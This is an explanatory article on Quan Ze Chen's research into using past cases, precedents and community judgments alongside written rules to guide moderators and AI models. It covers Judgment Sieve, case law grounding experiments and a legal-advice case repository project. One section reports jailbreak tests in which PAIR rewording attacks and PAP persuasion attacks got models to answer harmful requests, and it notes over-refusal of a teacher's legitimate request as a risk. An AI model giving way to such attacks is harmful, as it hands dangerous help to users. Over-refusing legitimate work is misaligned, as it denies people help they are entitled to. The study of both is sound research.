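# Quan Ze Chen on Specifying AI Behavior Through Past Cases and Community Judgments

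## Chen's research and the two sources of uncertainty in group judgments

Quan Ze (Jim) Chen is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies how groups can consistently decide many similar questions that have no agreed answer. Online moderators, essay graders, and people who decide how a chatbot should reply to a delicate request all face this problem. Chen's main proposal is that people and AI models should use past decisions on particular cases as well as written rules.

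Chen earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Washington under Amy X. Zhang, who heads the university's Social Futures Lab, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher with Zhang and Franziska Roesner. Chen's thesis, *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, is dated 2023 on its title page but 2022 in the university's record. The AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar processes for decisions about AI, now lists Chen as a team member on its *About* page. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024), which Chen co-wrote, lists both the foundation and the university as Chen's affiliations.

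### Rules, precedents and examples

In Chen's papers, a constitution is any set of written rules that people or models apply to cases. The rules can be very broad. *Case Repositories*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, gives "avoid dangerous and unethical responses" as a typical AI policy statement, and someone still has to work out what it means for a given question. A precedent is a past case and its decision, which people accept as a guide for a new case.

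Finding the right precedent in a large collection requires a way to measure similarity, usually by comparing embeddings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a program compares the lists. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Precedents can also steer a language model directly. A developer puts a few example questions and preferred answers before the new question in the model's input, and the model tends to follow their pattern. This requires no retraining, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the input.

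### Unsure judges and opposed judges

Much of the older research on crowdsourcing, in which many strangers are paid to label data online, treated conflicting labels as mistakes. If five workers disagreed about a photograph, researchers assumed someone had been careless, and they took a majority vote or screened workers better. This approach makes sense when a true answer exists, but less sense when workers are judging whether a comment is toxic.

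Chen separates two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity and disagreement. Ambiguity occurs within one person, as when an annotator cannot tell whether anybody is in a very dark photograph. Disagreement appears only when several people's judgments are compared. For example, one annotator may be quite sure that profanity alone makes a text toxic, while another is quite sure that it does not. Most annotation tools ask each person for a single answer and infer uncertainty from the spread of answers, so they cannot distinguish an unsure annotator who picks at random from a confident one who disagrees with the others.

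Statisticians have long distinguished uncertainty that better knowledge could remove from uncertainty that comes from chance. Chen finds this distinction unstable for human judgments. For example, differences in taste about swearing might look irreducible until a researcher records the annotators' cultural backgrounds and finds that these explain part of the variation. Chen's own distinction has the advantage of suggesting remedies, which are more information when information is missing and discussion when views conflict. These remedies don't always fit, though. Chen also counts it as ambiguity when a reviewer with no strong opinion has to rate a mediocre restaurant from one to five stars, and more facts about the restaurant might not help.

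### Precedents as a tool for human annotators

Chen first developed a way for people to use precedents. One chapter of the thesis presents this method, "case law crowdsourcing", which Chen and Zhang later adapted for language models and called "case law grounding".

An annotator sees a new case beside a list of decided cases, which a program ranks by embedding similarity. If a sentence in the new case seems irrelevant, the annotator can switch it off and the program ranks the list again. The annotator then picks positive precedents, whose reasoning carries over to the new case, and negative precedents, which look similar but rest on reasoning that does not apply. The annotator's judgment comes from the positive precedents, not from a verdict the annotator enters. If they all had the same outcome, that outcome becomes the judgment, and if the outcomes conflict, the judgment counts as undetermined.

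Chen tested this on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. He had 75 annotators judge 25 posts, with five annotators for each post in each of three conditions. One group worked from guidelines and fixed examples and chose between two labels. A second group used precedents. The third group also used precedents, but Chen removed the ten past cases most similar to each new one to see what happens when good precedents are lacking.

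To measure consistency, Chen coded the two verdicts as 1 and −1 and "undetermined" as 0, then took the standard error across annotators, which is zero when everyone agrees. It averaged 0.406 with guidelines and 0.227 with precedents, a statistically significant difference. Some of that difference may come from the coding, because only the annotators with precedents could answer "undetermined", and a middle value reduces the spread. If five people split three to two, the standard error is about 0.49. If one person on each side then changes to "undetermined", it drops to about 0.37, even though nobody has adopted the other side's verdict.

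The experiment also measured agreement between annotators. Annotators who used precedents were more consistent than those who used guidelines, even when Chen had removed the best precedents from the collection. Annotators with this thinned collection picked about as many positive precedents as those with the full one (1.21 each, against 1.15), so they seem to have settled for weaker matches. Chen warns that a badly matched precedent can produce judgments that are consistent but wrong. The one usable warning sign was that annotators agreed less on which precedent to choose. On average, 52.8% chose the most popular positive precedent for a case with the full collection, but only 43.0% did with the thinned one.

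Every judgment comes with a list of the cases behind it, so a community that later overturns a precedent can find and review the other decisions that relied on it, which it couldn't do with only a list of labels.

### How Judgment Sieve sorts the cases

Once uncertainty has been measured, it can be reduced by gathering background on a case or having people talk it through, but doing either for every case is expensive. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose a workflow that chooses which remedy to use for each case.

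It starts with a round of ratings in Goldilocks, an annotation tool from Chen's earlier work. Instead of choosing one point on a scale, each annotator marks a range of acceptable ratings, by comparing the item with examples that already have a place on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and annotator $i$ marks the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The ambiguity score of an item $x$ is the average width of the ranges from the group of annotators $N$:

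$$M_a(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} (u_i - l_i)$$

Disagreement depends on how far the ranges overlap. For each pair of annotators, Chen and Zhang take the share of $i$'s range that $j$'s range covers:

$$\text{Overlap}_{ij} = \frac{\max(\min(u_i,u_j) - \max(l_i,l_j),\ 0)}{u_i - l_i}$$

Wide ranges overlap a good deal by luck, which would make unsure people look as if they agreed. So Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap to expect if $j$'s range sat at a random place, which they take to be its width. They add up the results for each annotator, average over the group and flip the sign:

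$$M_d(x) = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[\text{Overlap}_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

A positive score means that people overlap less than chance would produce.

Two examples with invented ratings illustrate the scores. In the first, two annotators rate the toxicity of the comment "You would say that." One accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Both ranges are 0.6 wide, so ambiguity is 0.6. The ranges overlap by 0.5, or 83% of each range, compared with the 60% expected by chance, so disagreement is −0.23. The annotators agree with each other, but each is unsure how toxic the comment is.

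For "This policy is moronic," one annotator marks 0.1 to 0.2 because the target is a policy, and the other marks 0.8 to 0.9 because of the insult. Ambiguity is only 0.1. The ranges have zero overlap, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance, so disagreement is +0.1.

Oddly, if both annotators in the second example were even more certain and marked ranges only 0.02 wide, the disagreement score would drop to 0.02, because narrow ranges rarely overlap by chance. The distance between the ranges also doesn't matter once they are apart. An item that splits two very confident people still scores far higher than one on which they agree (identical ranges of that width would score −0.98), but it scores lower than an item on which two less certain people mark ranges that don't overlap.

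Items with an ambiguity score above a set threshold get added context, which for the first comment could be the message it replied to. Items with a disagreement score above a threshold go to a new group, whose members rate the item, see each other's ranges, discuss the differences in a live chat, and write a general guideline to settle similar disputes. For the second comment, they might write something like this guideline from Chen and Zhang's crowd workers: "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." The new guidelines are then added to the instructions for the whole task, and the group can run another round.

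### What the experiments found

Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies on 50 pairs of words, which annotators rated for relatedness, and on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which annotators rated for toxicity. They recruited 150 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected five ratings per item in each condition. They already had the context but withheld it in the first round. For a word pair, the context was a sentence using each word, and for a comment, it was the parent comment. Another 40 workers deliberated, which yielded six new guidelines for word pairs and five for toxicity.

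| Change from the first round | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the most ambiguous 10% of items, after added context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement in the most disputed 10% of items, after deliberation | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement across all items, after added context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The reductions in the first two rows were statistically significant, but they rest on very few items, since a tenth of 50 is five. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when rated again, regardless of what happens in between. No group rated the items again without a remedy, so we don't know how large that effect was. The other remedy provides a partial check. If selection alone explained the drop, context should have lowered disagreement on the disputed items about as much as deliberation did, but Chen and Zhang found no significant reduction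 from context.

The remedies also had side effects. In the most disputed word pairs, deliberation reduced disagreement but significantly raised ambiguity. Chen and Zhang suspect that the new guidelines made annotators consider word senses and indirect links they would otherwise have ignored. The two increases in the last row of the table are weaker evidence because neither met the paper's threshold for significance. When every item got the new guidelines, average ambiguity and disagreement both rose slightly, but not significantly.

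Chen and Zhang's central claim is that choosing a remedy for each item works better than applying one remedy to all. They tested this only in a simulation, using ratings they had already collected. They replaced the first-round ratings of the most ambiguous 10% of items with ratings made with context, then replaced those of the most disputed 10% with ratings made with new guidelines, and left the rest unchanged. Items in both groups got context, because earlier research had found that deliberation tends to fail when facts are missing. Average ambiguity and average disagreement were both lower than in the first round. The largest drops were 8.7% in disagreement for word pairs and 6.4% in ambiguity for comments. The overall reduction was not statistically significant when the unchanged items, at least 80% of the total, were included. Chen and Zhang ran only one round but expect repeated rounds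 to do better.

### What this means for written rules

To judge whether the comment "You would say that" is toxic, annotators need to see the earlier message, because they do not know whether the writer was teasing a friend or sneering at a stranger. The usual response to inconsistent decisions is to make the instructions more specific, but a more detailed definition of toxicity would not supply this missing context.

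Even then, the extra information may make a judgment less certain. The pair "bank, money" became more ambiguous after annotators read the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river." Chen and Zhang think the annotators had overlooked a real uncertainty. But the method could just as well have produced the ambiguity, because Chen and Zhang chose randomly among a word's senses when picking the example sentence.

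A new rule can help when the facts are clear and people still disagree, but they then have to interpret the rule. One group of workers wrote that causes and effects are more similar, and another wrote that words in a "natural progression" are, but annotators can still disagree about which description fits a given pair. Under the guideline "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", they must still decide what counts as condescending. Adding guidelines also makes it harder to find the one that applies, which is why content moderators already need long training. Chen and Zhang suggest borrowing from the law, where courts often refer to earlier decisions when a boundary is too intricate for a statute. A precedent could show what a group has judged condescending without anyone having to define the word, but it could not help a moderator work out what the writer of "You would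 say that" meant.

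## Case law grounding: deciding a new case from past decisions

Moderators have to interpret written rules, which different people read differently, and also know what the rules leave out. As Chen and Zhang (2025) argue in *Case Law Grounding*, many of a community's norms are never written down, so an outsider can know all the rules and still misjudge what members accept.

With a precedent, the judge can ask whether a new comment resembles one that moderators removed last month, which is a narrower question than what a ban on "low-effort" comments means. The legal principle behind this is *stare decisis*, which means standing by earlier courts' decisions.

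Chen and Zhang would keep written rules, which are short, cover many situations and let a community state its ideals. Each precedent applies to very few situations and reveals little about the community's general values, so precedents would supplement written rules where the rules are vague, incomplete or in conflict.

Some outside evidence suggests that important norms go unwritten. *The Language of Approval* (2025) audited the guidelines of five online communities and found that nearly all the rules dealt with eligibility, formatting and civility. The rules hardly ever mentioned the features that earned posts approval, such as numbers and comparisons. But the audit concerned what members reward, and communities may better document why they remove comments.

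Better drafting can also make rules less vague. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), researchers had a model check 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit against more and less detailed versions of the community's rules. The share of ambiguous decisions was 10.8 percentage points lower with the full text than with the headline rules. However, r/AskReddit's moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade, which few communities have done.

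### How the method reaches a decision

Case law grounding (CLG) starts with a collection of cases that a group has already decided. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case "precedent" if it is similar enough to support the same decision, or "doesn't apply" if it differs in an important way.

The new case gets the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, it gets the tied decision with the nearest precedent. If the judge selects no precedents, it gets the decision of the nearest retrieved case. CLG therefore always produces a decision, unlike the version in Chen's thesis, which returned "undetermined" when precedents conflicted.

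In this invented example, a moderator has to decide whether to remove a gaming forum post that invites people to a private chat server. The example uses five retrieved cases instead of 15.

| Distance from the new comment | Past comment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Invitation to a fan's chat server | Remove |
| 0.14 | Link to a server for a tournament under discussion | Keep |
| 0.18 | A moderator's link to the forum's own server | Keep |
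| 0.22 | Advertisement for a paid trading group | Remove |
| 0.30 | Link to a game developer's announcement | Keep |

The moderator marks the third case "doesn't apply", because the forum can advertise its own server, and selects the rest. This gives two votes for "remove" and two for "keep". The nearest precedent, at 0.10, was a removal, which breaks the tie in favor of "remove". If the program had counted all five cases, "keep" would have won by three to two.

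The selected precedents are binding because the judge gets no separate final vote. But the judge still has a lot of freedom in selecting them. In a keep-or-remove task, a judge can reach either outcome whenever both appear among the retrieved cases. If the moderator had also rejected the first case, for example, "keep" would have won two to one. The judge must name the precedents, however, so other people can check the choice.

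When a language model acts as the judge, the program gives it the new comment, one past comment and the decision on that past comment, and prompts it to assess whether the past comment is relevant. The program repeats this for each retrieved case, then counts the decisions in the same way.

### The 2025 experiment

Chen and Zhang tested CLG with five groups. Three were the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, from which they recruited 35 people to decide whether to keep or remove comments. (The r/AmItheAsshole participants were moderating comments, not deciding who was in the wrong in a quarrel, as in Chen's thesis experiment.) The other two groups were 60 crowd workers who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both of these groups had seen toxic content online, but only one had personally been a target of it.

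Participants used either CLG or written guidelines. The guidelines for Reddit were the community's own published rules, and those for toxicity were a list adapted from the instructions for an earlier rating study. Chen and Zhang also ran both methods with a language model, gpt-4-turbo-preview. A Reddit decision counted as accurate if it matched what the moderators had done. A toxicity rating counted as accurate if it matched the group's average rating in the earlier study, rounded to a whole number.

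| Group | Gain over guidelines, people (percentage points) | Gain over guidelines, model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant in every group except r/AmItheAsshole, for both people and the model.

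These are large gains, but the samples were small. Each person judged one batch of ten cases. r/Coronavirus had only one batch, with a target of three people for each method, while r/Games had two batches and r/AmItheAsshole had three. The result for people in r/Coronavirus was barely significant (p = 0.045). A strict correction for testing five groups would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the model's gains would remain significant, but the strongest result for people would be right at the threshold (p = 0.010).

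When the model used precedents, it also answered up to 15 separate questions about each case, and the program combined the answers. When the model used guidelines, it made only one decision per case. Combining many answers might improve accuracy whatever the questions are about, and Chen and Zhang didn't test this with the guidelines.

They simulated decisions with fewer cases to check whether a judge needs as many as 15. Accuracy leveled off at about three to five cases for some groups, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Retrieving very few cases gave erratic results, partly because sometimes none of them had the right outcome.

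### Does binding the judge help?

After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow from the precedents. In the four groups where CLG helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. Chen and Zhang conclude that showing people similar cases isn't enough and that the precedents need to be binding. But they report no direct test of binding decisions against free ones, and two methods may not differ significantly from each other even when only one of them significantly beats guidelines.

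In r/AmItheAsshole, the pattern reversed. Free decisions were significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines, by 20.0 points, while binding precedents added only 3.3 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's moderators are unusually lenient in ambiguous cases, such as when they suspect a story is made up, so there is less for precedents to clarify. This could explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why people did so much better when they could depart from the precedents they had chosen.

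Binding might also help just by pulling people's answers toward a count of the decisions in all the retrieved cases. If similar comments usually get the same decision, a program could do well using that count without any judge. The 2025 paper plots simple counting as a reference line but reports no test of the difference between it and CLG.

An earlier version of the paper, *Case Law Grounding* (2023), reports figures for a comparison on 48 difficult cases from each of two tasks, moderating Reddit comments and judging r/AmItheAsshole quarrels. The researchers chose cases on which simple counting, using either the nearest case or the nearest ten, was right no more than half the time.

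| Method | r/AmItheAsshole verdicts | Comment moderation |
|---|---|---|
| People with guidelines | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| People with precedents, deciding freely | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| People with binding precedents | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with guidelines | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with precedents | 87.5% | 93.8% |

For people, the gain from binding precedents over guidelines was significant only for moderation. Both people and the model did better with precedents than simple counting did, so choosing among the cases seems to help. However, the test put counting at a disadvantage because the researchers picked cases where it failed. On a typical day's comments, counting might do just as well with almost no effort.

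### What counts as accurate

The 2025 experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a group's past judgments. This suits a method for reproducing a group's decisions, but it doesn't measure whether those decisions were good. If moderators had been unfairly removing comments from one set of users, a judge who followed their precedents would tend to repeat the unfairness and score higher for it.

It also gave the people with precedents an advantage, because they saw examples of the decisions they were trying to match. The advantage was especially large for toxicity, where both groups of raters shared one list of guidelines. Judges could learn from the past ratings, but not from that list, how people who had been targets of abuse rate posts differently from people who hadn't, and what each group means by a 3. A fairer test would have included guidelines written for each group.

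Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured accuracy differently, against labels they assigned to 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky using the platform's policy. They gave AI models either the detailed policy or examples of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, did about equally well both ways. Its F1 score, which combines how many unsafe posts a model catches with how often its flags are right, was 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 2.7% of the sample was unsafe, so these scores depend on about 27 posts.

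Precedents had no clear advantage when accuracy was no longer measured by agreement with the platform's own decisions. Majumdar and colleagues also judged about 16% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had flagged to be safe. An archive of past decisions can therefore contain many that a careful second reader would reject.

Their results also raise the question of whether to retrieve typical precedents or similar ones. Models did better with typical examples of each violation than with the examples most similar to the new post, which led them to flag too many posts. But the models were given ten similar examples of each type of violation and only ten safe posts in total. CLG retrieves the nearest cases regardless of outcome, so a harmless post that closely resembles the new one can appear alongside harmful ones.

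### Adding precedents to rules

Chen and Zhang recommend using rules and precedents together, but their experiment only compared one with the other. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested the combination in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They gave two models, Jev and Laya, a full list of rules, with or without the five most similar past cases. Both models take ordinary text as input but return a choice or a probability instead of written text. For each comment, the models had to select the rule it broke or indicate that it broke none.

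| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points before rounding, which is good evidence that precedents can add something to rules. Even with its gain on the wider set of communities, Jev scores only slightly above the 50% that a program would get on either Reddit test by always answering "no rules broken". Laya improved on the Facebook test but hardly changed on the other two, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

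Neither model had to select or follow precedents. They saw the cases and decided freely, much like Chen and Zhang's participants when they gave their own decisions. Jev's results therefore suggest that precedents can help without being binding. Mazzoni and Failla caution that retrieved precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias.

### Training a model on cases

CLG leaves the model unchanged and shows it precedents each time it makes a decision. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead include cases in training. They build on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They worry that a model with a long list of rules will apply them too rigidly. For example, it might refuse to help a teacher who wants students to practice attacking a website built for the class.

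Jin and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples of safety reasoning. One version of each model learned from reasoning about detailed rules, and another from reasoning about illustrative cases and a very brief set of principles, such as respect for social norms and the law.

Their full method, Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment (CADA), uses the brief principles and cases in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model receives a harmful request and scores −1 if it complies, 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning, and 1 if it writes out its reasoning and then refuses. A further penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model.

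The researchers then tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests. In PAIR attacks, another model keeps rewording the request, while PAP attacks use persuasion. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

| Model and attack | Original model | Trained on detailed rules | Trained on brief rules and cases | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 38.0% | 30.5% | 20.4% |
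| Llama-3-8B, PAP | 19.4% | 15.0% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 76.2% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 23.0% |

CADA did not make the models more likely to refuse safe requests. Llama answered 89.1% of them, up from 88.0%, and Deepthought answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

These results fit Chen's view that cases can help where rules are hard to apply, but they don't show how much the cases contributed. Jin and colleagues shortened the rules and added cases at the same time. They didn't train a model on brief rules without cases, or on detailed rules with cases, so the improvement may have come from dropping the detailed rules. They also didn't run CADA's reinforcement learning with rules alone, so the effect of the cases in the last column is just as unclear.

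Another experiment gives some reason to suspect the detailed rules. When the researchers put them in the original Llama-3-8B's prompt, without any training, the success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 44.4% to 78.3%. Brief rules with cases raised it slightly less, to 72.2%.

CADA's cases also differ from precedents in Chen's sense because they illustrate good safety reasoning and no community decided them. Chen's method is meant for questions on which groups may reasonably disagree, but CADA's training treats every request as one the model should refuse. CLG also lets people trace an answer back to the case behind it, which they can't do after CADA's training.

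### Conflicting and outdated precedents

Chen and Zhang acknowledge that CLG greatly simplifies legal reasoning. In CLG, a judge selects precedents but doesn't have to explain what makes them similar to the new case, a point lawyers often argue about. When the selected precedents conflict, CLG takes a vote, even though the conflict may mean that the group hasn't settled the question. Chen and Zhang suggest that a jury of community members could decide such cases, or that people could discuss them.

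If a group's values change, precedents would tie new decisions to views its members no longer hold. Chen and Zhang propose retiring precedents that judges rarely cite and letting judges flag past decisions they disagree with. They haven't built or tested either feature.

CLG also needs decided cases. Moderators usually have an archive of them, but it may contain nothing on difficult questions that users' posts haven't raised yet. The developers of a chatbot that answers medical or legal questions may have no accepted decisions, so someone would first have to write cases and find people to judge them.

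## Building a store of judged cases: the Case Law for AI Policy project

Chen and four colleagues took on this job in 2023, starting with chatbots that people ask for legal advice. Their Case Law for AI Policy project was one of ten that each received $100,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI's call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), invited teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. One suggested question was when, if ever, an AI assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice. OpenAI did not promise to act on the results.

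Chen worked with Zhang, fellow University of Washington researchers K. J. Kevin Feng and Inyoung Cheong, and King Xia, an independent attorney. Feng was lead author of *Case Repositories*, which sets out the method, and Cheong was lead author of a study of legal experts. Most of the ten teams asked people for general principles. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), an outside review, describes the Case Law team as the exception because it started from particular situations.

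### From 33 questions to a case repository

A case repository is a collection of questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with people's judgments about which kinds of answer are appropriate. Feng and colleagues propose building one in four steps.

First, the researchers collect a small set of realistic questions. For the law, they gathered 33, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what its legal strategy should be. The games are free, but the company sells in-game items, runs ads, and collects and sells user data.

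Next, experts review each question with sample answers, each illustrating a response strategy, or general way for a model to reply. The paper lists five: warning that the question may violate the content policy, refusing and recommending a professional, giving general advice, giving a specific answer with facts, and asking a follow-up question. For the game company, the specific answer mentions a federal law on children's online privacy, and the follow-up question is whether the game is meant for children. The experts decide which answers they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving and identify the facts that affect their decision. For this case, they wanted to know where the company operates, what data it collects, whether minors play, what the terms of service say, and whether the companies supplying the ads also collect data.

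In the third step, a language model rewrites the question to vary one of these facts. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three versions that differed in what the ad suppliers do:

- The ad suppliers collect no data.
- They collect data but don't share it with the game company.
- They collect data and share it with the game company.

If people judge the last two versions differently, the sharing probably matters to them. Comparing any of the three rewrites with the original is harder, because GPT-4 also narrowed the owner's question from legal strategy in general to privacy, advertising and consent rules. Someone who prefers a more specific answer to a rewrite may just be responding to the narrower question.

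In the last step, crowd workers from the public see a question with five answers and rate each answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct the rewritten questions, so a worker who noticed that GPT-4 had narrowed the game owner's question could restore the original wording. Corrected questions go back for rating. Feng and colleagues consider a question a poor precedent if it lacks key details or people don't much care how the chatbot answers.

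When another game developer asked something similar, a chatbot could look up the closest judged questions and answer in the way people had found appropriate. Because the judgments are stored outside the model, different models could use the same repository. But Feng and colleagues don't say how to turn the ratings into a decision. For example, the paper doesn't say whether the chatbot should give the game company the specific answer if raters find it highly appropriate but also likely to harm others who ask the same thing.

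### What the legal experts wanted

The fullest results come from the second step. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops held in August 2023 with 12 attorneys, four law professors, three law students and a legal researcher. Eighteen of the 20 were based in the United States. The first of the two papers reports six workshops and five response strategies, while the second reports seven of each.

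The seven strategies ran from least to most forthcoming, and Cheong and colleagues later scored them from 0 to 6. They were giving a content warning (0), refusing (1), sympathizing and refusing (2), giving relevant information without an opinion (3), helping the user work through the question (4), helping the user work through possible outcomes (5), and recommending actions (6). Experts picked a few cases from 20 chosen at random, marked the strategies they thought suitable or wrote their own, and then discussed their reasons.

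Most choices fell in the middle of the range. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose recommending actions. The paper also scores each expert based on the most forthcoming strategy they accepted in each case. These scores average 4.0, which corresponds to helping the user work through the question.

The experts varied widely around the average. A law professor and the legal researcher accepted nothing beyond refusal in either of their cases, while an attorney and a law student accepted recommended actions in both of theirs. Some of this difference may come from the cases, since the experts chose their own.

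Experts who regularly used AI in daily life tended to accept more forthcoming answers, but those who used it at work were less inclined to. With only 20 people, the statistical model as a whole was not significant (p = 0.08).

### Information, advice and follow-up questions

Most experts thought a chatbot could give legal information but were wary of it giving legal opinions. American lawyers already make this distinction. State laws against the unauthorized practice of law bar people without a license from advising others on their legal problems, but generally let them share information. For example, a chatbot could tell a user that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but telling someone who had fallen asleep drunk in a parked car whether that counted as drunk driving would be giving an opinion. The experts also counted recommending actions, predicting who would win a case, and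 weighing costs against benefits as opinions.

The line isn't always clear. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1966 Connecticut case in which a court found that a booklet on trusts and taxes amounted to unauthorized legal opinion. The experts' own choices were also less strict than these limits suggest. The paper cites the attorney and the law student, among others, for the limits on cost-benefit analysis and prediction, yet each accepted recommended actions in both of their cases. They may have been describing the legal limits without wanting chatbots to follow them. Or people who state a general rule may make exceptions when they see a particular case, which is one reason to collect judgments on cases.

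Many experts wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, because people who aren't lawyers often leave out facts that matter. The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the team's plain-language account of the workshops, describes an immigrant whom the federal DACA program protects from deportation. If police charge that person with drunk driving, a conviction could lead to deportation, which could completely change the strategy for a plea bargain. But the experts' answers suggest that a chatbot can't be expected to ask about DACA every time someone mentions a drunk-driving charge, so it should warn users that its answer may be incomplete.

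Follow-up questions also encourage people to reveal more, and conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer. If a user admits to a crime, a court could order the chatbot's provider to hand over the record. Liability was another concern, because clients can hold lawyers responsible for negligent advice, but AI companies' terms of service often leave users to bear the consequences of a bad answer. One attorney argued that this gap makes uncontrolled chatbot advice in effect the unauthorized practice of law.

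Cheong and colleagues sorted the experts' considerations into four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 8 | Location, age, access to a lawyer, reliability of the account |
| The question | 9 | Missing contract terms, area of law, what is at stake |
| The AI system | 5 | Accuracy, confidentiality, accountability, bias |
| Effects of the answer | 2 | Harm to the user, harm to other people |

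They give the total as 25, although the numbers in their text add up to 24. They expect the group on AI systems to become outdated fastest, because the experts had the chatbots of 2023 in mind. Better models may have eased the worries about accuracy, but greater accuracy would not make a conversation confidential or make anyone liable for a mistake.

The list is useful to someone writing a policy, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer any of the 33 questions. Nineteen experts judged two cases each and one judged four, for a total of 42 judgments, little more than one per question. Cheong and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show how each consideration changes the appropriate answer. A developer who knows that a user's age matters, for instance, still doesn't know whether a 15-year-old should get a refusal or a simpler explanation.

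### Missing results

Neither paper reports any public ratings or tests a model that uses the repository. OpenAI's call required each team to involve at least 500 people, but the papers report only on the 20 experts. As of August 2026, the University of Washington project website still had a notice to "stay tuned" for results from a pilot of the public ratings. It was also still recruiting experts for workshops on medicine and mental health.

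Some outside descriptions suggest that the project got further. Moats and Ganguly's summary table lists it as having tested case repositories for training a model's behavior. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, said in a talk published as *Collective Alignment* (2024) that the team had used cases and judgments to form policies for steering AI models. The two papers contain no such test. Caputo's legal essay *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), written mostly in 2024, notes that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model.

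So there is evidence that the method draws detailed considerations out of experts, but not that the resulting repository would improve a chatbot's answers. The case law grounding experiments don't show this either, because their judges chose among a few fixed labels and had many past decisions to draw on. A chatbot has to write an answer, and the answer can be bad even when the strategy behind it is right. For example, a model that rightly decides to give the game company specific facts might still cite the wrong law.

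### Would people accept the precedents?

Any precedent about how a chatbot should behave will have some people who disagree with it. The team argues that people can accept a decision they dislike if they accept how it was made, as they do when they lose a vote. The team therefore writes on the project website that the people an AI tool affects should help decide its precedents. These would be a representative group of the public for a public chatbot and the community that uses it for a private one.

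Researchers could test this claim about how people react by showing participants precedents they disagree with, explaining to only half of the participants how the decisions came about, and asking everyone whether the chatbot should follow those precedents. The Case Law papers report no such test, though another grant team studied how people saw its process. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), that team found that the public still regarded a process using AI as legitimate when it also included steps such as expert editing or a final vote.

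A skeptic could object to much of how the Case Law team carried out the early steps. The researchers chose the 33 questions themselves, from Reddit and cases their attorney knew, so legal problems that people rarely post online could easily be missing. They found the experts through mailing lists and personal networks. They took the response strategies from what OpenAI's models already did, so a rater who wanted the chatbot to find the user a free legal clinic would have no such answer to rate. The planned raters were crowd workers, who may not represent the public or people who need legal help. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't involve clients of legal services.

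These choices are reasonable for a pilot, and a larger project could change all of them. Changing opinions are harder to deal with. OpenAI reports that many of the grant teams found that public views changed often, even from day to day. A precedent that most raters supported one month might lose a vote the next, and the team has no rule for when to hold a new vote.

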